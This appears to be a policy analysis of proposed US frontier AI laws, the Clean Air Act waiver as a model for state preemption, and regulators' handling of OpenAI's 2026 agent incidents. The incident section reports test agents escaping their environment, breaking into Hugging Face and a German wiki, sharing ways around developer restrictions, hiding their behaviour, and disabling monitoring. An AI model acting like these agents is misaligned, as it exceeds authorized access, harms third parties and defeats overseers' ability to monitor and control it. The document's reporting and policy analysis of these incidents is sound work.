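Two proposals from early December go further than FRONTIER. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues.

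| | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer get approval before release? | No, but the government can block a dangerous model | Yes | It must meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary can block release |
| Who tests? | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

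MONITOR would turn the administration's informal reviews into a licensing system. SAFE would apply earlier, with the government testing models before developers use them internally as well as before release. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

SAFE is also the first bill to address recursive self-improvement directly. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Their main complaint is that most of the act would not take effect for 18 months, although the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. FRONTIER's July text was somewhat faster, with incident reporting due to start within 180 days and frameworks within a year.

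Some of the industry's leaders want similar controls. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September for slower development. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government authority to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Like SAFE, his plan puts evaluators inside companies and tries to control the development of models as well as their release.

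A system of private verifiers could start with fewer public employees, but the verifiers may not be able to assess the most sensitive dangers. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway. This protects companies from a slow regulator, but it could also allow the release of the models that are hardest to evaluate.

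### The argument for a ceiling

Supporters of a ceiling want developers to have one set of rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, who prefers uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork". Ball's draft statute adds that varied state rules fragment safety practices and hurt startups and open-source developers most. The current frontier statutes are too similar to cause much of either problem, but a floor would not stop one state from requiring a training method that another forbids.

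National security is another reason for central control. Evidence about how a model could help build a weapon is dangerous in itself, and the risk of a leak grows with each state that demands it. States can reduce this risk by accepting redacted documents, as California does. The July bill lets state attorneys general opt in to receive confidential incident reports, which suggests that its sponsors did not consider the risk decisive.

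The cost argument rests largely on CCIA's flawed $600 billion estimate. A better economic argument is that companies might accept strict federal duties in exchange for relief from state law, and a floor gives them little relief. Broadband Breakfast asks whether a floor would leave the industry with the same patchwork of state laws it has now. It largely would, though the federal standard would replace weaker state rules.

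### The argument for a floor

Supporters of a federal floor see the states as a backstop in case the federal rule is weak, late or unenforced. The July bill risked all three problems. It was weak because its test for precautions was permissive and its thresholds could only be raised.

Americans for Responsible Innovation focused on the delay, arguing that the market for verifiers would take years to set up while preemption would start immediately. If the July bill had become law on January 1, 2027, and had displaced the existing state statutes, companies would have stopped reporting incidents to the states that day, but the federal reporting system might not have opened until the end of June. Federal frameworks and compliance audits would have followed in January 2028. Verification would have come later still, because the largest developers would have had a year after the first license was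 issued to hire a verifier, and the bill set no deadline for issuing that license.

Enforcement would have depended on an office that the bill barely established. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the definitions created the post of under secretary, who would have had to write nearly all the rules. The July bill funded the office only through registration fees, which were only to cover the cost of registration. The Commerce Department also has a poor record on deadlines, as its overdue list of "onerous" state laws showed.

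The sponsors' answer on enforcement was that state attorneys general could sue under the federal law. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion article on the June draft, presents this as a way to combine one standard with two levels of enforcement. State suits would help if federal officials did nothing. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would stop while the federal one continued, and a lenient federal settlement might end the state's case permanently.

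Defenders of a ceiling can reply that Congress should fix these faults instead of relying on dozens of state legislatures as a backup. Congress could delay preemption until the federal duties are in force, and end it if they lapse. That would be a reasonable compromise for dealing with delays, but it would not help if the federal standard were in force and too weak. Nobody has yet tried a federal frontier standard, so it seems safer to start with a floor and consider a ceiling once there is evidence of how well the standard works.

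### The votes in the new Congress

Little time remains in the present Congress, which ends in early January. Any bill that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to Saxena, Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing on FRONTIER in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. By September, eleven related bills had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the floor.

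By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the new Congress. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. Most bills in the Senate need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all voted together. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

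President Trump has given reasons to expect a veto. In September, he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported. His administration's March framework sought preemption and opposed a new federal body to make rules for AI generally, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE would each create a regulator and leave stronger state laws in place. But Trump signed the September accord, so he may accept some federal duties, especially if they resemble what the companies have already promised.

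The change to a floor has made the bill easier for Democrats to support and harder for Republicans. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which would also set a floor. The July bill had three sponsors from each party. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, but Trahan says they are still talking. SAFE has one Republican backer. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain under divided government.

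The most likely compromise is probably a federal floor with a narrow ceiling on a few subjects, such as the form and timing of incident reports, where differences between states cost companies money and add little safety. Supporters could attach it to the annual defense bill, as backers of a moratorium on state AI laws tried to do with their proposal in 2025, because a president is less willing to veto the defense bill over one provision than to veto a standalone bill.

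## Car emissions: a federal standard with room for one stricter state

In 1967, Congress compromised between a floor and a ceiling for car emissions. The Clean Air Act sets a federal standard for new cars and lets California set its own. Other states can adopt either standard but cannot set their own.

### How Congress arrived at two standards

California began limiting car exhaust in the early 1960s because of smog in Los Angeles. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes how carmakers first opposed these limits and then argued that California was a special case. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own rules. A federal official told Congress in 1965 that as a carmaker you "would go out of your mind" trying to design engines for each state's standards, according to the National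 Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

Congress at first favored barring all 50 states from regulating emissions from new cars, but California's delegation negotiated an exception. The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) reports that the delegation argued that California had unusually bad air and more experience regulating emissions than anyone else. Representative John Moss called the state "a unique laboratory" whose inventions the whole country could use.

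### The waiver test

Section 209 of the act bars states from setting emission standards for new vehicles, though they can still regulate how people use them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can waive this ban for any state that had adopted standards before March 30, 1966, which only California had done. The process has four steps:

1. California adopts a standard and determines that its standards are, "in the aggregate", at least as protective of public health and welfare as the federal ones.
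2. It asks EPA for a waiver, and EPA invites comments and offers a public hearing.
3. EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds that California's determination was arbitrary, that the state does not need its standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that they are inconsistent with the section of the act on federal standards, which takes account of feasibility, cost and the time manufacturers need.
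4. Once EPA grants the waiver, California can enforce the standard.

Congress added the words "in the aggregate" in 1977, according to the legislative history on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal law. The phrase lets California set a looser limit on one pollutant if its standards as a whole are protective enough. The FRONTIER Act still needs a rule of this kind for comparing state and federal law.

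### The ban on a "third vehicle"

Section 177, also from 1977, lets other states adopt California's standards without asking EPA. An adopting state must have a federally approved air quality plan, and its standards must be "identical to the California standards" (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas*, 2001). California and the adopting state must also both give carmakers at least two years' notice.

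These states may not restrict the sale of a car that California has certified, or do anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle". Carmakers therefore have to build at most two versions, which Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* calls "federal cars" and "California cars".

Carmakers have still disputed what "identical" means. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. v. NYS Dept. of Env. Cons* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York, 1993), they argued that New York had violated both the requirement of identical standards and the ban on third vehicles by copying California's tailpipe limits but not its rules on cleaner fuel.

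By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. Together with California, they accounted for about 40 percent of new cars and other light vehicles and 25 percent of new heavy vehicles.

### Greenhouse gases and the fight over waivers

For decades, the waivers caused little trouble. The Congressional Research Service counts more than 100 requests since 1967. EPA denied one and granted another but later withdrew it. Both decisions concerned greenhouse gases, which California began regulating under a 2002 law.

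| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2008 | EPA under President Bush denies a waiver for greenhouse gas limits |
| 2009 | EPA under President Obama reverses the denial |
| January 2013 | EPA grants a waiver for later models, up to 2025 |
| September 2019 | EPA under President Trump withdraws the 2013 waiver for models from 2021 on |
| March 2022 | EPA under President Biden restores it |
| January 2025 | EPA grants a waiver for a rule ending sales of new gasoline-powered cars by 2035 |
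| May–June 2025 | Congress and Trump cancel that waiver and two for trucks |
| June 2026 | EPA sends Congress four older waivers to review |
| September 2026 | A federal judge blocks the move |

The arrangement worked best under Obama. In a 2009 agreement, EPA promised California a waiver for model years 2017 to 2025, California agreed to accept cars that met the federal greenhouse gas standards, and carmakers dropped their lawsuit. The companies could then build a single fleet for the whole country. In AI policy, California's acceptance of the federal standards would be called equivalence.

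The agreement ended after a change of president. In 2019 the first Trump administration returned to the argument behind the 2008 denial, that greenhouse gases spread evenly around the globe and so California had no special local need to limit them. When it withdrew California's waiver, 14 other states and the District of Columbia also lost the power to enforce the greenhouse gas standards they had copied from California.

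In 2025, opponents turned to the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent agency rules without the 60 Senate votes that most bills need. A cancellation also bars substantially similar rules in the future. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian both considered a waiver to be an order concerning one state, not a rule, but the Senate voted along party lines to cancel the waivers anyway, according to Living on Earth's *CA Clean Air Tool Revoked*. A post on the legal blog Notice & Comment defends the move, arguing that such resolutions are ultimately statutes. California and other states sued, and the case was still open in mid-2026, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA Sends 4 More California Vehicle Emission Waivers To Congress* (2026).

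The waivers that EPA sent to Congress in June 2026 went back as far as 2009, and one covered lawn and garden equipment. California sued again. EPA argued that the law bars courts from intervening, according to Law360's *EPA Says Calif. Can't Stop Congress From Reviewing Waivers*. On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell ordered EPA to treat the four waivers as orders again while the case continues. She wrote that the waivers "explicitly state that they are not rules," according to Random Lengths News' *Court Stops Trump’s EPA From Trying To Kill California’s Clean Air Regulations* (2026). The injunction does not restore the three waivers that Congress canceled in 2025.

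### California's effect on the rest of the country

California has clearly influenced national standards, but it is hard to say by how much. Fu and Phillips-Robins say the threat of conflicting state rules pushed Congress to act in the 1960s. In 1977, a House report cited California's experience as evidence that tighter emission limits need not reduce fuel economy. LAist says the state's rules helped spur catalytic converters, cleaner fuel and electric cars. The federal greenhouse gas standards of 2010 and 2012 followed directly from the agreement with California. But none of this evidence shows what EPA and the carmakers would have done without California.

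Critics object to the cost and to California's influence over the national car market. A House committee report on a 2023 bill to restrict the waivers cited the cost and functionality of electric vehicles and consumer preferences. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, argues that EPA has given California "de facto regulatory authority over the nation's motor vehicles industry." The Heritage Foundation's *Biden’s California Waiver* adds that Congress made the exception for smog, but California now uses it for global climate goals.

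A law review article, *Shelby County to Clean Air Act* (2024), answers that climate change has made California's local air pollution worse, so the state still has a special need. In 2024, a federal appeals court also rejected the argument that the Constitution bars Congress from treating California differently from other states. The complaint about California's influence is partly fair, since carmakers cannot easily ignore 40 percent of the market. But the states that follow California chose to, and carmakers can still sell cars that meet only the federal standard in the other 32 states.

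### Proposals for an AI waiver

*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) is probably the closest proposal by a legal scholar. Hung suggests that Congress set minimum standards for AI and let states add to them, as a different part of the Clean Air Act does for state air quality plans. He also proposes waivers that would let states try new safeguards, for example against bias in hiring or predictive policing. He models these waivers on Medicaid, the health program that states run under federal rules, and would not limit them to one state.

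Fu and Phillips-Robins use the history of car emissions to argue that industry adapted to two standards "but not more", and they think model development would benefit from uniform rules. They do not propose a waiver for AI. The Center for American Progress also cites the Clean Air Act as a model for AI, but it describes a general minimum that any state can exceed, whereas only California can write a stricter standard for new cars.

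Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, argues that nobody can work out in advance which level of government should regulate which part of a new technology, and that Congress should preempt narrow groups of state laws as problems appear. This is a reason for caution about a permanent waiver for one state, which would settle much of that division early. But the car waiver has lasted partly because it fixes who may write a stricter standard and leaves the content open. Bullock would also match preemption to the federal rules that replace state law, so an AI version of section 209 should preempt state law only on subjects where developers have federal duties.

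### Who would hold the waiver, and who would grant it

If Congress again used a cutoff date to choose the state, the date would determine how many states qualified. Only California had enacted a frontier AI law by November 2025, but New York and Illinois had also done so by August 2026. If all three received waivers, developers could face four standards, including the federal one.

California is the obvious choice for a single waiver, because it legislated first and several leading developers have their headquarters there. But Illinois is the only state that requires a yearly audit. If an AI law copied section 177, Illinois would have to drop that requirement unless California adopted it too.

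California would also struggle to show a special need for its own AI rules. Los Angeles had worse smog than other cities, but an AI-assisted biological attack could happen in any state. An official who wanted to refuse a waiver could reuse EPA's argument about greenhouse gases almost unchanged. Moss's argument about a laboratory fits AI better, so Congress should probably leave out the test of "compelling and extraordinary conditions".

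The Commerce Department would be the natural place to decide on waivers, either through CAISI or the new regulator in the revised FRONTIER Act. Like EPA, both would answer to a president who might oppose state regulation. Congress could limit this risk by making each waiver take effect automatically after a few months unless the agency proved a specific fault. It could also restrict withdrawals and state that a waiver is an order, to prevent a repeat of the 2025 maneuver.

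A deadline would also speed up decisions. EPA took more than 19 months to decide on the rule against gasoline cars and almost three years on one for heavy trucks. A safety rule for frontier models could be out of date by then, and requiring two years' notice before other states could apply it would lengthen the delay.

Congress would also have to decide what happens if the federal standard disappears. The law professor Daniel Farber suggested to LAist that California could argue it needs no waiver once EPA stops regulating greenhouse gases, but still request one in case that argument fails. An AI law could avoid this dispute by lifting the ban on state rules whenever the federal duties lapse.

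### What "identical" would mean

The three state frontier laws would fail a requirement that they be identical, if only because California allows more time for incident reports. Identical reporting rules would define an incident the same way, set the same deadline and count it from the same event. Each state could still receive its own copy of the report.

Leaving out the whistleblower section would raise the same question for New York as leaving out the fuel rules did. A developer could say that New York had copied only part of California's standard, and the state could answer that whistleblower protection is a separate subject. Congress should list the parts that states must adopt together.

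Even if New York copied Illinois's audit requirement word for word, a developer might still have to pay for two audits, or the two states' attorneys general might disagree about whether one audit was adequate. The car rules avoid this problem by requiring other states to let in any car that California has certified. States that adopted California's AI standard could likewise be required to accept any audit that California had accepted.

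A federal AI law modeled on the emissions rules could either let states set their own penalties or make them match California's. For cars, only the standards have to be identical. For other engines, such as those in lawn equipment, a state must also match California's "implementation and enforcement", according to the text that the National Academies reprint. The wording for cars would probably let New York keep its $3 million penalty for repeat violations, while the wording for other engines would require it to use California's $1 million maximum.

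### One model for every state

Dealers sell each car in a particular state, so a manufacturer can send cars built to California's standard to Los Angeles and cars built to the federal standard to Houston. A frontier developer serves both cities with the same model. It can add a filter or block a feature for users in California, though people can disguise their location. Training the model differently for California would require paying for a second version.

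How much this matters depends on the duty. A developer can easily follow two sets of rules on safety frameworks, audits or incident reports. But if California required a change to training, the developer would probably make the change for everyone. The federal standard would have no practical effect on that point, and people in Texas would get California's rule even though their state hadn't adopted it. In Reason, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute makes this objection to state AI laws in general: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment."

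The spillover can improve safety. A single AI model built to California's standard would protect users everywhere, whereas most Americans still buy cars that only have to meet the weaker federal standard. Each additional state that adopts California's car rule therefore brings more clean cars, while states that copied its AI rule would then add little except more attorneys general to enforce it.

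Regulators can measure a car's exhaust in grams per mile and compare it with a limit. They have no such unit for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon, so an agency would have trouble deciding whether California's AI rules were as protective "in the aggregate" as the federal ones. It could judge a reporting deadline or an auditor's independence much more easily.

Unlike a car, which pollutes when someone drives it, usually after a sale, an AI model can do harm before it has any customers. A California waiver would do little about a Texas company that uses its model only for its own research, so Congress could not rely on California to make up for a weak federal standard.

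## OpenAI's 2026 incidents and the authorities that had to be told

On several occasions in mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI was apparently still testing got onto the open internet and used or broke into other organizations' systems without permission. Two of these cases show how overlapping reporting rules work in practice. In one, agents took over a German website, and in the other they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

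### What happened, and when

In the first case, thousands of agents turned DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit, into a message board where they swapped answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had used wikis this way but disputes that this was a hacking attempt, as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports.

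In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped the test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

| | German website | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents active | May 11 to July 2 | July 9 to 13 |
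| OpenAI learned | Some weeks before September 4 | No later than July 21 |
| European Commission learned from OpenAI | Unclear | Before OpenAI's public statement |
| California's attorney general involved | Date unknown | "Since the start", according to him |
| Public learned | September 4, from researchers and Reuters | July 16, from Hugging Face; July 21, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's detailed account | None known | August 26 |

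OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face case and let outsiders investigate, as Fischer and Presta note in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). But it kept quiet about the German site for weeks, according to the Reuters story that NDTV carried as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. Outside researchers found the edits in late August while searching the internet for stray agents.

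It is still unclear whether OpenAI reported the German case to the European Commission. On September 7, a Commission spokesman answering questions about the German site confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI but would not give its date. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that the company had reported the Hugging Face intrusion but not the German one. The spokesman may have meant the Hugging Face report. If so, the Commission may have learned about the German site from the news.

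### Who was owed a report

| Authority | OpenAI's duty to report | In force at the time? | Did harm have to come first? | What the authority did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery | Yes | Usually | No known action against OpenAI |
| California attorney general | None under SB 53, which he enforces | n/a | n/a | Investigated and sued |
| New York and Illinois | Within 72 hours | No, starts January 2027 | Usually | Nothing under these laws |
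| Other states' attorneys general | None specific to frontier AI | n/a | n/a | Joint letter; subpoena from Alabama |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | None | n/a | n/a | Opened an industry-wide inquiry |
| EU AI Office | Without undue delay | Yes, but no penalties until August 2 | Disputed | Demanded information |
| German authorities | Where applicable, under the same EU article | Same | Same | No known action |

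Under SB 53, OpenAI had until August 5 at the latest to report the Hugging Face intrusion to California's emergency services office, if it had to report it at all. The law's clause on loss of control applies only if someone is killed or injured, and there is no sign that anyone was hurt. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the law's definition.

The clause on deception comes closer to applying, because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. On the German site, agents shared ways to hide their behavior, which looks a lot like deceiving their developer to get around its controls. But the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and cheating on technical tasks is far less serious than killing 50 people.

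The Hugging Face agents are better evidence of catastrophic risk because they broke into another company's servers. However, the clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception. According to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, OpenAI had asked the models to attempt "advanced exploitation", so OpenAI could argue that the test provoked the evasion. That argument seems weak, because testing whether models can hack other systems is different from testing whether they deceive their developer.

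Nobody outside the company and the state can tell whether OpenAI filed a report anyway, since these reports are not public.

### California's suit

Attorney General Rob Bonta already had some leverage over OpenAI. In 2025, he was one of the officials who approved its restructuring in return for a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena around October 1, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, he filed a 31-page complaint against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

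IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two legal claims:

- **Unfair competition.** California bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and let its agents into other organizations' systems without authorization.
- **Public nuisance.** A public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

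Neither claim depends on SB 53's definition of an incident, so Bonta does not have to show that anyone was injured. He alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public. Many of these losses of control may have harmed nobody. Bonta also cites an episode on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security. The company allegedly detected an escaped agent within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

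OpenAI responded that Bonta appears to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical report, an independent report, stronger safeguards and notices to the affected organizations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Both accounts could be true, since a company can give briefings and still leave detailed questions unanswered. No court has ruled on any of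 the allegations.

The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two companies would owe a total of $400,000, less than half the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count many more violations, for example by treating every misleading statement as one.

The other remedies probably matter more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and he wants a judge to order changes to its practices. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that such an order could require better monitoring of agents, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could prevent that account from coming out.

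### Other states and Washington

In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena, which its attorney general announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

That announcement called the incident a "massive" data breach. But state data breach laws mainly protect personal information, and Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported rogue attacks exposed none. So these states had to start from what OpenAI and Hugging Face had already published.

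No federal law clearly required a report either. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization, but it is hard to say who had that intention when the agents acted by themselves.

OpenAI had spent weeks discussing its latest models with federal officials before releasing them widely, but these informal reviews concerned misuse by customers. They did not address incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, which mainly involved an unreleased internal research model.

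Myrow reports that the FTC opened an industry-wide investigation after the Hugging Face intrusion, though such inquiries can take years. The agency can ask whether the companies told the truth about safety, much as Bonta has, but no FTC rule requires developers to report an escaped agent.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Lori Trahan called for congressional hearings, and 20 House members signed a letter asking for them. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) found no committee preparing a hearing in early September, when most members were away or campaigning.

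### The AI Office and Germany

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. On July 31, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about recent hacking incidents before those incidents became public, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. Anthropic's models had gained access to three organizations' systems during tests.

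Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta think this arguably leaves out the intrusion. The Commission's guidance does include cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

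The act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Many specialists therefore think it does not apply to these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, but a Commission official thought it can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The official's reading makes more sense for safety, since otherwise a developer could avoid the duty by keeping its most dangerous models in the laboratory. A court might still find that the text does not support that reading.

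The AI Office has used its new powers cautiously. By September 1, the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. In October, it judged as inadequate the information OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered, and demanded details about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. It had not found a violation or imposed a fine.

It also confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, in which agents targeted the software registry RubyGems in May. OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and could not confirm researchers' claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

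Article 55 also requires reports to national authorities where applicable, as Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* explains. No German authority seems to have said publicly that OpenAI contacted it about DseWiki, or that it is investigating. If OpenAI contacted none of them, that may not be a violation, because the AI Office is the main recipient.

### Sharing between authorities

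The clearest cooperation was among American states. Besides the letter from the 15 attorneys general, Bonta and a bipartisan group of other attorneys general wrote to Congress in September asking for regulation of large AI models. There is no public evidence that California, the FTC and the AI Office shared what they had learned. California and the AI Office separately asked the same company about the same intrusion, and both found its answers inadequate. The AI Office may have first seen the figure of 80 losses of control when Bonta published it.

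A government that depends on OpenAI's goodwill to learn of an incident may hear about it late, as Australia did. In June, an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering this to tell the government, and did so by writing to a general public inbox. It later apologized for waiting until its internal investigation was complete. An agreement between governments to pass on incident reports could have helped Australia only if OpenAI had first reported the incident to one of the members.

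### Gaps, dates and enforcement

In the United States, the main failure was a gap in the law. Federal law required no report, and California law probably did not cover incidents without injuries. The start dates of the New York and Illinois laws made little difference, because both states copied California's definition. Even if those laws had been in force in May, OpenAI probably would not have had to report, though the deadline for any required report would have been shorter.

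The dates mattered more in Europe because the Commission had no power to fine OpenAI when the agents were active. But OpenAI knew about the German site for some weeks before September 4, so at least part of its silence probably fell after the Commission gained that power. If Euractiv is right that the company never reported the incident, the German and RubyGems cases are the most likely examples of non-compliance, provided the act covers them. The AI Office could test this by making a formal finding, which the company could challenge. In California, the alleged non-compliance concerns Bonta's subpoenas.

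California's proposal of November 2026 would close the largest gap by requiring reports of any loss of control, whether or not it causes harm. Most reports would be due within two days, according to Wiblin. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have closed the gap in the same way.

But a deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident does little if the developer isn't monitoring its agents. OpenAI probably learned about the German site only after the agents had stopped using it. In October, the company reported that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Unless the law also sets a standard for monitoring, a developer that monitors its agents poorly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to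 report.

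## California's November 2026 plan and the question of who should act first

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Governor Newsom ordered two state agencies to work out how California should tighten its frontier AI law. They published their recommendations on November 18. Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards, license the evaluators who check them, and could shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. None of this is law yet. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office on January 4, 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov.-elect Xavier Becerra names transition team* (2026), and will have a large influence on how much of the plan is enacted.

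### The September order and the auditor laws

Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on September 18 and gave the agencies until November 16 to report. According to Random Lengths News, they had to consider four changes:

- placing a licensed evaluator inside each company's laboratory;
- having evaluators verify the safety documents that SB 53 requires;
- requiring a "kill switch" and checking regularly that it works;
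- counting losses of control, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, as critical safety incidents.

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, had included both outside audits and a kill switch.

The order also sped up two laws that Newsom had signed on September 9. Senate Bill 813 creates a state credential for independent verification organizations, which also appear in the FRONTIER Act. The bill gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must show the agency which benchmarks and methods they would use and how they manage conflicts of interest. Verification organizations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

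SB 813 makes hiring one of these organizations voluntary for developers but offers a small incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit done to a standard under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Under Assembly Bill 1405, only auditors on a state register may conduct audits required by state law from January 1, 2029. They must stay independent of the companies they audit, and the public can report misconduct, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Since SB 53 requires no audit, the register will do little for frontier safety until California makes audits compulsory.

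The order moves the deadline for the verification organization criteria up eight months, to May 1, 2027. The date for the register is less clear, because Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives both May 1 and December 1, 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

### What the November report recommends

Newsom presented the 85-page report in Washington and offered it as a template for federal rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The table compares the report's main proposals with current law and with what Becerra has said about them.

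| Subject | California law now | November recommendation | Becerra's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets a minimum for all of them | Supports standards |
| Outside evaluation | Voluntary | Compulsory, by licensed evaluators, during training, development and deployment | Supports independent verification |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, usually only after harm | Within 48 hours, for any loss of control | Promises "full incident reporting" |
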